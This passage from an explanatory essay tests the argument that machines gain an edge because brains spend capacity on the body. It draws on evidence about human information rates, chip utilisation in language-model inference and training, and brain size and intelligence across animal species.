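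Paralysis removes work from the motor system, but there is no good evidence that it improves thinking. People who can't move their limbs after a spinal injury usually keep their mental abilities, as do many people with locked-in syndrome, who can move little except their eyes. One reason their thinking doesn't seem to improve may be that the motor cortex still handles movement. Zheng and Meister mention a device that used brain electrodes to decode the handwriting a paralysed person intended to produce, at 90 characters a minute. This would be impossible if the areas that plan hand movements had switched to reasoning.

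Some people are born without a cerebellum, which normally holds 80 per cent of the brain's neurons. Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had only fluid in its place. She didn't speak intelligibly until she was about six or walk on her own until about seven, and as an adult she had mild mental impairment and problems with movement. She could still hold a conversation, so ordinary thought is possible without most of the brain's neurons. But her case doesn't show what happens when neurons are freed from bodily work, because hers were missing. If anything, her impairment suggests that the cerebellum helps with thought rather than just competing with it.

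All of these people's brains still had to keep them breathing and their organs working, and most had to control movement as well. Several of the conditions also involve damage, which can hide a benefit. And adult brains reorganise less than young ones, so someone paralysed at 40 isn't a good guide to a brain that had never controlled any limbs. These cases are evidence against a large, automatic gain from taking work away from an existing brain, but they can't show how well a brain would think if it had developed without a body.

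### Machinery for seeing, but none for programming

Bostrom gives a reason to expect freed capacity to be of limited use. In the passage reproduced by AI Impacts, he argues that people have dedicated machinery for music, language and social life, as they do for vision, but not for engineering, computer programming or business strategy. For these they must rely on what he calls "clunky general-purpose cognition". He expects a machine with specialised modules for those fields to have a big advantage.

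If he is right, a brain can't freely move capacity from one task to another. A programmer who closes her eyes relieves her visual cortex of much of its work, but she can't use the freed capacity to write her program. A computer can stop decoding video and immediately use the same circuits for something else. Anyone who adds up a brain's neurons or synapses as a single quantity C, then subtracts a share for the body, assumes that the brain can do this too.

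The evidence from blindness limits Bostrom's point without refuting it. The visual cortex can learn to process language if it never receives signals from the eyes, so its usual function depends partly on its inputs. But that change takes years and starts in childhood. Bostrom's argument also suggests that people lack the right kind of machinery for programming, and might still lack it with twice as many neurons.

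### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister asked how much information people can handle per second. According to Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they searched studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records for activities whose speed they could measure, rather than running new experiments.

Zheng and Meister measure information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits can identify one of 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities. To find a person's information rate, they estimate how many different actions the person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, pressing A instead of B counts, but pressing A slightly harder doesn't.

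An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, which might suggest five or more bits per character, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. The rate is therefore

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

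Typists depend on this predictability. When they have to type random characters, they slow down a great deal.

Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it, to check whether slow fingers limit how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Blindfolded cubers tend to spend about as long looking as moving, which suggests that their hands are not much slower than their perception.

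Memory contests give similar figures. One champion memorised the order of a pack of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second, and another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Estimates for speech and reading are higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second, and the estimate for recognising objects goes up to 50. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower figure of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the process that selects what the conscious mind deals with. "Tens of bits or fewer" would describe these results better than ten, but the difference is small compared with the next number.

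The human eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, and each can transmit about 270 bits per second. One eye can therefore take in about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9 and divide it by 10 to get a ratio of 10^8. This means the senses gather about a hundred million bits for every bit that affects what a person does.

Zheng and Meister explain the ratio by distinguishing an "outer brain" from an "inner brain". The outer brain handles sensation and movement, which involve millions of signals at once. The inner brain takes the few bits that matter at a given moment, combines them with goals and memories, and decides what to do. These are ways of working, and the two researchers don't draw an exact anatomical border between them. Their main example of the outer brain is the primary visual cortex, where about 10,000 modules work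 in parallel, each on a small patch of the view. Their main example of the inner brain is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the head, which seems to handle one task at a time.

### What the figure leaves out

The ratio depends on where the input is measured. The nerve from the eye to the brain carries at most about 10^8 bits per second, because the retina has already compressed the picture. Measuring there lowers the ratio to 10^7. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested and reports older estimates of about 10^7 for vision and at most 40 for conscious processing. Those estimates give a smaller but still very large ratio of a few hundred thousand.

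In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a more serious objection, that the calculation leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. If it included them, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the low figure for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

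Zheng and Meister considered unconscious processing in their paper, but mainly as a route for learning. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match what they saw. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning that fact takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Neith reports that when commentators suggested the brain processes much more unconsciously, Meister answered that this is possible in principle, but that he knows of no case in which someone learned or responded much faster than expected in that way.

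The kitten example doesn't answer Sauerbrei, whose point is about control, not learning. Zheng and Meister's own rule is to count differences that matter to the task. Small differences in muscle force don't matter when someone is typing, but they determine whether someone who has just tripped falls, so there is a good case for counting them. Laboratory tests of fast arm movements gave only 10 to 12 bits per second, but they measured whether the hand reached its target, not the coordination of muscles that got it there. Zheng and Meister's only figure for a whole animal's steering is 0.62 bits per second, calculated from the turning force of a tethered fly, so it covers one direction of movement and not free flight.

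Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, shows how both sides could be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second about which face to turn. Each turn involves gripping, positioning the fingers, coordinating muscles and correcting by touch, but these aren't counted separately because they all serve one choice. The figure of 10 bits per second measures how fast people make choices, while trained movements, the spinal cord, the cerebellum and even the shape of the cube handle the details.

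If Sauerbrei is right that balance and movement involve far more information than conscious thought, this supports the full-capacity argument's second premise, that the body takes up much of the brain. But it weakens the third premise. A channel that carries ten bits per second could not carry the millions that balance and movement require, so most of this work must happen elsewhere and can't be what slows thought down.

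### Sharing a supply or waiting at a bottleneck

Houses on the same water main share a supply. If one household turns off its shower, the others get better pressure. A library with a single lending desk has a bottleneck, and closing the reading room doesn't shorten the queue at the desk. The full-capacity argument assumes a shared supply, in which whatever the body stops using goes to thought. If thought has to pass through several stages, its overall rate is

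overall rate = the smallest of r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on

where each r is the rate of one stage. If the senses can handle 10^9 bits per second and the decision stage can handle 10, doubling the first figure leaves the overall rate at 10.

Removing bodily work could still free some time at the bottleneck. If a fifth of a hiker's decisions on a rough path are about where to step, she can free that fifth for other things just by sitting down. The size of this gain depends on how many decisions the body requires, not on how much of the brain the body occupies.

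More neurons would help if a shortage of them caused the bottleneck, but Zheng and Meister think this is unlikely. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions in monkeys, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The prefrontal cortex has about a billion, enough for 5,000 flies, so Zheng and Meister ask why it can't run even a few tasks at once. They found no convincing proposal for the limiting resource. There may be more than one such resource, since *Artificial Stupidity* lists separate limits on what people can consciously perceive, hold in mind and act on.

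The comparison with flies isn't conclusive, because a simple laboratory choice between two options may need far less machinery than ordinary thought. Making tea involves about 45 small subtasks, and Zheng and Meister suggest that the inner brain may need its billions of neurons to keep switching the right signals to the right place. If so, extra neurons might help, but only if they joined this switching system, which freed visual or motor tissue wouldn't do automatically.

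Having evolved to control a body may limit the brain's thinking in ways that have little to do with its capacity. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer animals towards food. An animal can take only one path at a time, so it has no need to work out several at once, and human thought may have inherited this one-at-a-time design. Jiang adds that brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals of very different sizes, and cites a suggestion by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that muscle speed helped set the brain's pace. Both ideas are speculative, but if they are correct, removing the body now would leave these limits in place, because they are part of how the brain is built.

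A low rate of output can also require a lot of computation. A mathematician who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true ends up with a one-bit answer. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, used 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce a picture of 1.2 million bits to a choice among 1,000 categories, which is about 10 bits. If the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's figure, a person who produces 10 bits per second uses the equivalent of 10^14 FLOP per bit. Some of this computation serves the body, but the rest may improve the quality of those 10 bits. If so, more computation could make each decision better without making decisions any faster. Zheng and Meister's figures can't rule this out because they measure only the rate.

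The third premise is therefore weaker as a claim about the number of thoughts than as a claim about their quality. Better thoughts would still require the extra capacity to reach the circuits that do the thinking, and blindness and paralysis give little sign that this happens on a large scale. The factor of 1.2 to 2 from the brain's budget compares hardware, and a person freed from bodily work would probably gain much less.

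A machine might not have this bottleneck. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. A machine that could do this would have a large advantage over a person, and nearly the same advantage over a human brain with no body to run.

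## Whether a machine gives its whole capacity to one task

The fourth premise of the full-capacity argument is that a machine can give all its capacity to one task. This is partly true. Unlike brain tissue, a chip can switch all its circuits from one program to another at once, and a computer in a data centre doesn't need to reserve any circuits for running a body.

But a machine that is free to use all its capacity on one task may not do so. A chip's data sheet gives its maximum calculating speed, and the chip often calculates far more slowly on a single problem. The fraction of the maximum that it reaches is the share u in the algebra from the first section, and the brain has the advantage whenever u is below 1 − b.

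### One conversation on one chip

Many companies run language models on NVIDIA's H100 chip, which can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists nearly twice that speed, but the higher figure assumes that half the model's weights are zeros the chip can skip. NVIDIA notes on its data sheet that the speed is half as high for ordinary models. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, which delivers 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to the processing circuits.

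Suppose the chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to finish one before it can start the next. The small, fast memory beside the circuits holds only tens of megabytes, far too little for the weights, so the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes again for every token. The speed is therefore at most

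3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second ÷ 7 × 10^10 bytes per token ≈ 48 tokens per second

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. The conversation uses

48 tokens per second × 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token ≈ 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is 0.7 per cent of the chip's maximum. The chip can calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but this would only halve the percentage, because arithmetic doesn't limit the speed of the conversation.

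Real systems may not reach 48 tokens per second. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user. In the main test, the H100 reached only 27 per cent of its maximum memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower chip, reached 81 per cent. Chen attributes this to the H100 finishing each small operation so quickly that it has to wait for the computer's ordinary processor to start the next one. Launching the whole sequence of operations at once made the H100 1.26 times as fast and hardly changed the L4. This supports Chen's explanation, but most of the gap remained. A 70-billion-parameter model has larger operations, so it would probably lose a smaller share of its time to such waiting.

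Monitoring tools can overstate how much useful work a chip is doing. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of an H100 running four language models. The chip multiplies numbers in blocks of 64 rows, and a single conversation fills only one row. When the models were writing for one to eight users, the chip averaged 9.4 per cent on the usual measure of how busy it is during the main multiplication steps. At most an eighth of each block contained real data, so the useful share of the chip's capacity was roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent, in line with the calculation above.

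The same steps averaged 92 per cent when the models were reading new prompts, because a model has the whole prompt from the start and the chip can load a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. The fourth premise is therefore nearly true when a machine reads a long document, but far from true when it writes a reply to one person.

### Keeping the chip busy by sharing it

Companies that run language models avoid most of this waste by batching, or processing many conversations together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. In the example, the chip would reach its maximum arithmetic rate with about 150 conversations. Each would still get up to 48 tokens per second, and the chip would write about 7,000 tokens per second in total. The chip therefore achieves high utilisation while writing by serving many users at once, and each user gets about 1/150 of the calculation.

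Memory may run out before the batch is that large. A model keeps a working record of each conversation so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. One 32-billion-parameter model that Siavashi and colleagues tested needs 256 kilobytes per token for this record. The 10 gigabytes left over in the example would therefore hold fewer than 40,000 tokens. With 150 conversations, each would get about 250 tokens, or a few paragraphs. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains that the output of such a system depends heavily on how many requests fit in the chip's memory. Operators can make room by spreading a large model over several chips.

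One mathematician could fill a batch with 150 attempts at the same proof, and the whole chip would then be working on one problem. This is the best case for the premise, but it is more like hiring 150 mathematicians who each work at the usual speed than giving one mathematician 150 times the capacity. The benefit therefore depends on how well the problem divides up.

### Comparing the conversation with a brain

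The conversation uses 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 1/150 of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. Carlsmith's figure covers everything the brain does, including seeing, moving and learning from experience, while the model is only writing, so the ratio doesn't show that the model thinks as well as a person with 1/150 of the computation. Excluding half the brain's computation as devoted to running the body would change the ratio to about 1/75, but it wouldn't make the two jobs any more alike. The comparison also omits the computation used to train the model.

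The usual figure for both an H100 and a brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, but the chip's figure is a maximum, while the brain's is based on the low average rate at which neurons fire. An estimate based on the brain's fastest firing would be hundreds of times higher, and by that standard the brain would have low utilisation too. It is fairer to compare the capacity each system uses, and by that measure an H100 holding one conversation does far less than a brain.

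Comparing memory access gives a different result again. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, who points out that chips from around 2022 could perform about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. He puts the brain's ratio near one to one, because a synapse both stores information and calculates with it. The brain's synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second, and each spike uses a stored connection. The H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 one-byte weights per second, which is between a third and a three-hundredth of the brain's rate.

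If capacity means memory bandwidth, the machine in the example uses all of its capacity for one conversation, but it has less capacity than a brain. Whether the premise is true of a chip at a given moment depends on which of the chip's resources one measures.

### Parameters that contribute nothing to the task

Many large models leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters are divided into groups called experts, and a small part of the network, the router, picks a few experts for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model that uses four of its 128 experts, and 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters, at a time. The larger models below come from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's own model, Beam, and lists several competitors.

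| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used for each token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5% |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |

The idle parameters in a mixture-of-experts model take up memory but require no arithmetic, so they don't waste FLOP/s. Designers choose this arrangement because it lets a model store a lot of knowledge while using little computation on each token. It also helps when a chip serves a single user, because the chip has to read only the chosen experts.

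Using only a few experts for each token makes batching less effective, though, because different tokens need different experts. If a model uses four experts out of 128 for each token, each expert handles on average one token in 32. The batch then has to be 32 times as large for each expert the chip loads to process as many tokens as the weights would in a model that uses all its parameters.

A model without experts has the opposite problem, because it uses all its weights for every token. When it proves a theorem, the chip also multiplies by the weights that store French vocabulary, recipes and celebrity gossip, much as a person's brain keeps processing smells while they do mathematics. Measures of utilisation don't reveal this unrelated work, since they count all the arithmetic the model requires as useful. A program built for one task can leave out unrelated knowledge and so be much smaller.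 One chess network, for example, has fewer than 50 million parameters.

### What large training runs lose

Training seems a better case for the premise, because thousands of chips work for weeks on one model. Engineers measure how well they do with a ratio, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

utilisation = tokens processed per second × FLOP needed per token ÷ maximum FLOP/s of the chips

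The guide recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent. The figure isn't higher partly because each chip has only part of the work and must exchange results with the others. The guide estimates that this takes up about 10 to 15 per cent with 64 chips. If engineers also split the model into four stages, like an assembly line, the later stages wait for the earlier ones at the start of each batch, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. This idle time takes up another 15 to 25 per cent.

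Chips exchange data more slowly when they are farther apart. *Piper* (2026) measured a sharp drop in bandwidth once the chips were in different machines. Chips must also wait for one another to reach the same point in the computation, and *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) argues that simulations of future hardware tend to leave out this delay because they count only the time spent moving data.

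Published figures for whole training runs vary widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40 to 70 per cent for leading models. But The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was getting about 11 per cent, according to someone who had seen an internal memo. xAI had around 500,000 chips. A researcher at a competitor called 11 per cent appallingly low but said that most companies struggled to exceed 40 per cent.

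Reflection AI reports that the main training run for Beam used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Utilisation was 21 per cent during normal running, and 18 per cent on average once the slow periods after restarts are included. Only 77 per cent of the time went on steps that counted towards the final model. Multiplying the last two figures shows that about 14 per cent of what the chips could have calculated over the whole period went towards the final model.

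Failures caused much of the lost time. The run recovered 103 times, typically taking about ten minutes to resume and another 50 to get back to 95 per cent of normal speed. Failures and restarts took up about 3.3 days, or 15 per cent of the run, not counting 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. This is the training run's closest equivalent to the brain's work of keeping the organs functioning, which uses no more than about 4 per cent of the brain's synapses.

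The ratio u/(1 − b) compares a machine's capacity for a task with that of a brain of the same nominal size. The brain's budget suggested that b is between 15 and 50 per cent, so the machine would need a utilisation above 50 to 85 per cent, depending on b, to have more capacity than the brain. At Beam's 21 per cent, it would have between a quarter and two-fifths as much. At 40 per cent, it would have between a half and four-fifths, and with a single conversation on an H100, about a hundredth. Only the highest published figures for training could give the machine an advantage, and at 70 per cent it would have one if b were above 30 per cent.

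### Robots have a body to run

A robot has to use some of its computing to interpret camera images, keep its balance and control its limbs, so it has its own b. It also can't use batching to keep its chip busy because, as Chen points out, it has no other users to share the chip with while it waits for its next token. Its designers can't simply add more chips, because the robot has to carry them and power them from a battery. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, about 35 times as much as a brain.

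Chen tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters because some robots use models of that size to choose their movements. One of these models took 62 milliseconds per token on the L4. If each command to the limbs required seven tokens, a robot using it could issue about two commands a second, which is too slow to recover from a trip.

Designers can keep the quick reactions on board and leave the rest to a computer elsewhere, as Good expected. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* suggests that one AI might steer several robots, with a simple autopilot handling ordinary movements and passing on only the difficult decisions. Similarly, the human spinal cord and brainstem control much of walking. The AI would then need little of its own capacity to control the robots, but the autopilots would still need hardware.

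A robot still has one advantage over a person, because when it is parked, it can use its balance and vision circuits to work on a proof.

### What better software and chips can recover

Low utilisation is partly an engineering problem, which engineers keep finding ways to reduce. Reflection AI found that one routine in Beam's training program took up so much of each chip that the communication routines had to wait. Replacing that routine cut the time per training step by 10 per cent.

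Storing each weight in fewer bits helps a single user more directly, because the chip has less to read. Cutting the weights to a quarter of their size should let the model write about four times as fast. When Chen tried this on the L4, two common methods made the model only 1.05 and 1.4 times as fast, but a third, better suited to the chip, made it 3.6 times as fast. The robot in the example could then issue about eight commands a second instead of two.

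Another method, speculative decoding, uses the idle arithmetic capacity. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass through its weights, keeping those that match what it would have generated. If the 70-billion-parameter model gained four tokens from each pass, its limit would rise from 48 to about 190 tokens per second, minus the time spent on prediction. Beam has a 1.93-billion-parameter model for this purpose.

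Even with speculative decoding, a single user uses far less than the chip's full capacity. *PAPI* (2025) analysed a 30-billion-parameter model on an A100, the H100's predecessor, with eight guesses at a time. Memory still limited the speed with 16 conversations in a batch. Arithmetic became the limit only in batches of more than 32, and only for the steps that use the shared weights. Memory still limited the steps that read each conversation's own record.

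New general-purpose chips don't necessarily narrow the gap. By the figures in *PAPI*, the A100 can perform about 160 operations for each byte it reads, and the H100 about 300. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the H100 improved on both arithmetic and bandwidth, but more on arithmetic, so memory limits more of the work of writing. Some specialised designs move memory closer to the circuits, and the system *PAPI* proposes does some of the calculation inside the memory. Yet when *LIMINAL* (2025) modelled chips with conventional memory and chips with much faster memory, both used 1 per cent or less of their arithmetic capacity with small batches.

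A manufacturer could raise utilisation by leaving out most of the arithmetic circuits. An H100 with the same memory bandwidth but 1/150 of the FLOP/s would be almost fully busy with one conversation, and the fourth premise would be true of it. It would take longer to read a prompt and write no faster.

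## Brain size and intelligence in animals and people

The fifth premise of the full-capacity argument is that more capacity on a task yields more intelligent performance. This can be tested by comparing brains, which range from about a milligram in a honey bee to several kilograms in an elephant. Sotala cites correlations between brain size and intelligence among rats, among people and across species, and infers that more parallel processing could make a digital mind generally more intelligent.

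Comparing species also tests the second premise. Biologists have their own version of the idea that the body uses up part of the brain, and they have tested whether it helps predict which animals are intelligent.

### Subtracting the body's share

Large animals tend to have large brains. In his 1973 book *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence*, Harry Jerison attributed this to the work of running a large body, which has more muscle to control and more skin sending signals. In his theory, only brain tissue beyond what a body of that size needs is available for intelligence. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* describes this surplus as brain space freed for more demanding work, which is almost how the full-capacity argument is worded.

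Jerison measured the surplus with the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain size divided by the brain size expected for its body:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × P^0.667)

Here P is body mass, and both masses are in grams. The part in brackets is the brain mass expected for a mammal of that weight. Because the exponent is about two-thirds, an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as large.

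According to BrainFacts' *Does Brain Size Matter?*, the brain makes up 2.0 per cent of body weight in people and 2.7 per cent in marmosets, which are very small monkeys. At that share, a 65-kilogram person has a 1,300-gram brain. The formula predicts 0.12 × 65,000^0.667, or about 195 grams, so the person's EQ is 1,300 ÷ 195, or 6.7. A 300-gram marmoset has a brain of about 8 grams and a predicted brain weight of 5.4 grams, so its EQ is 1.5. The person's EQ is much higher even though the marmoset's brain is larger relative to its body. The table adds three more animals, using typical weights.

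| Animal | Body | Brain | Expected brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmoset | 300 g | 8 g | 5.4 g | 1.5 |
| Capuchin monkey | 3 kg | 70 g | 25 g | 2.8 |
| Person | 65 kg | 1,300 g | 195 g | 6.7 |
| Gorilla | 120 kg | 480 g | 290 g | 1.6 |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,600 g | 3,500 g | 1.3 |

The expected brain is the average for mammals of a given weight, and the average mammal also does some thinking, so the body's share, b, cannot be read directly from this table. If the body used exactly the expected brain, b would be 1/EQ, which is 15 per cent for a person and 77 per cent for an elephant. The figure for people is close to the earlier estimate for organs and movement. But a mouse has an EQ of about 0.5, so its body would need twice as much brain as the mouse has.

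### Which measure predicts test results

Testing Jerison's theory requires intelligence scores that don't depend on brain size. Robert Deaner and colleagues produced such scores for primates in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (2006), which pooled the results of many earlier experiments. Most primates rely on sight and have good control of their hands, so the same tests should suit most of them. According to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*, the researchers ranked 24 genera (groups of closely related species) on nine kinds of task, such as solving a maze. Very few genera did well on one kind and particularly badly on another. Great apes ranked near the top and lemurs near the bottom.

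*Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability* (Deaner et al., 2007) compared eight measures of brain size as predictors of these scores. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, were good predictors, but measures that corrected for body size were not. For example, capuchins have a higher encephalization quotient than gorillas, but gorillas do better on the tests.

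MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In one, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then swap in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the other, the animal finds food under the same container several times, watches someone move it to another container, and has to resist going back to the first. Brain size again predicted performance better without a correction for body size.

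The same pattern appeared in a test of short-term memory. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) used results from 421 animals of 41 species. Each animal watched someone hide a treat under one of three identical cups and had to pick the right cup immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. Each doubling of brain size went with about 8 percentage points more correct choices, while EQ had no clear effect. In the full sample, the effect of brain size was weak and just missed significance after a correction for testing several measures. It was much clearer among the 11 species with at least ten animals each, probably because an average based on one or two animals is unreliable.

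But the test may not have measured memory as intended. Larger-brained species already did better with no delay, when there was hardly anything to remember, and as the delay grew, their scores fell just as fast as those of smaller-brained species. Van Schaik and colleagues think attention also affects the results.

*Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* reports that neither total nor relative brain size predicted lemurs' scores on a test of whether they respond to where a person is looking. But with just six species, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

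### What the tests imply for the second premise

In these studies, subtracting the share of the brain attributed to body size makes predictions of intelligence worse. If large bodies used up a lot of brain, subtracting that share should improve the predictions.

The tests count against Jerison's claim that the body's demands on the brain grow steeply with its weight, but they don't show that the body's share of the brain is small. If every primate used exactly half its brain to run its body, the half left for thought would be proportional to the whole. Total brain size would then predict intelligence as well as the size of the thinking half did, and dividing by the brain size expected for the animal's weight would only add error.

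The brain size an animal needs for a given level of intelligence may grow slowly with body size. In *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021) estimated how brain size changes with body size among animals with the same body plan and the same intelligence. They used primate species whose males are much heavier than the females, treating the two sexes as equally intelligent, and found that brain size grows as body mass to the power of about 0.27. At that rate, a body ten times as heavy needs a brain about 1.9 times as large, compared with 4.6 times under Jerison's formula. Their correction fits the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

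The memory study cites a related formula for the part of the brain that serves the body, 0.065 × P^0.27. With weights in grams, this gives 1.3 grams for a 65-kilogram person, or a thousandth of the brain. This isn't a credible value for b, because it is lower than any estimate based on what brain regions do. But it suggests that extra body weight by itself requires very little extra brain.

A larger body plausibly doesn't need a much larger brain to control its movements. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* points out that elephants have as many limbs as mice and move them in much the same way. But *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (Willemet, 2013) shows that larger mammals have larger spinal cords, so some demands must still rise with size.

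Large animals may also have large brains for reasons unrelated to running their bodies. A comment in the online discussion *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* suggests that any animal would benefit from a better cerebellum, but only a big one can carry it. Carel van Schaik, a co-author of the 2007 study, thinks large animals gain more from intelligence because their longer lives give them more time to benefit from being adaptable.

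### The case for relative size

Elephants and whales have brains several times as large as a person's, but few people believe they are more intelligent, which is a problem for using total brain size to compare intelligence. *Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Brain-Mass Correlations in Eutherian Mammals* defends EQ on these grounds, as a way to compare mammals of very different sizes. Deaner himself thinks some correction for body size is probably necessary, and adds that men generally have larger brains than women although there are no consistent sex differences in IQ. But he claims that most of the link between brain and body size exists because larger animals are more intelligent, so removing all of it discards much of what researchers want to measure.

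EQ also has problems that a weaker correction for body size would reduce. It changes with body weight even if the brain stays the same, so a person who loses a fifth of their weight raises their EQ by 16 per cent. Something similar can happen in evolution if a species' body shrinks or grows before its brain does. *Why big brains?* reports evidence of such a lag in carnivores but not in primates, though a reanalysis of the primate data in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* found one there too.

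The exponent is also in dispute. *A Review of Effects of Environment on Brain Size in Insects* quotes another equation for mammals, with an exponent of 0.76. For the animals in the table, this equation lowers a person's EQ from 6.7 to 5.4 and an elephant's from 1.3 to 0.7, which moves the elephant from above average to below average. Willemet argues that no single exponent can be right, because brain and body size are related differently in each group of mammals.

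People have the highest EQ under either equation, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues say this is why researchers came to regard EQ as the best indicator of cognitive ability. That is a poor reason to trust a measure, since researchers already assumed that people would rank first, and the result doesn't test how EQ ranks other species. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues also note that the African elephant's EQ is similar to a camel's or a squirrel's, which doesn't fit how elephants behave.

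### Counting neurons instead of grams

Using weight to measure capacity may explain part of the problem with elephants. Herculano-Houzel found that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger. In primates, the same increase makes the brain only about 11 times as heavy. Lefebvre (2012) also describes the number of neurons in primates as growing in step with brain size. A brain built like a rodent's, with as many neurons as a person's, would weigh about 35 kilograms. Brain weight may therefore predict intelligence well among primates because it is a good substitute for the number of neurons, but poorly between groups because brains of the same weight can have different numbers of neurons.

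Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, so its cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex, despite weighing twice as much. If cortical neurons matter most for intelligence, elephants should rank below people and close to the great apes, which roughly matches their behaviour.

Whales don't fit this result. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. They sampled thin slices of tissue instead of dissolving the brain, so the whale and human counts aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in method seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Either these animals are far more intelligent than anyone has been able to show, or the number of cortical neurons is also not enough to measure intelligence.

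Some birds do better on intelligence tests than their brain weight would suggest. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave the transparent-tube test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, and could not distinguish their performance from that of great apes. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Both species made almost no mistakes, though, so the test was too easy to show which has more self-control. A broader comparison by Pika and colleagues (2020) partly avoids this problem. They gave eight young ravens tests designed for apes, covering quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. At four months old, the birds did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests.

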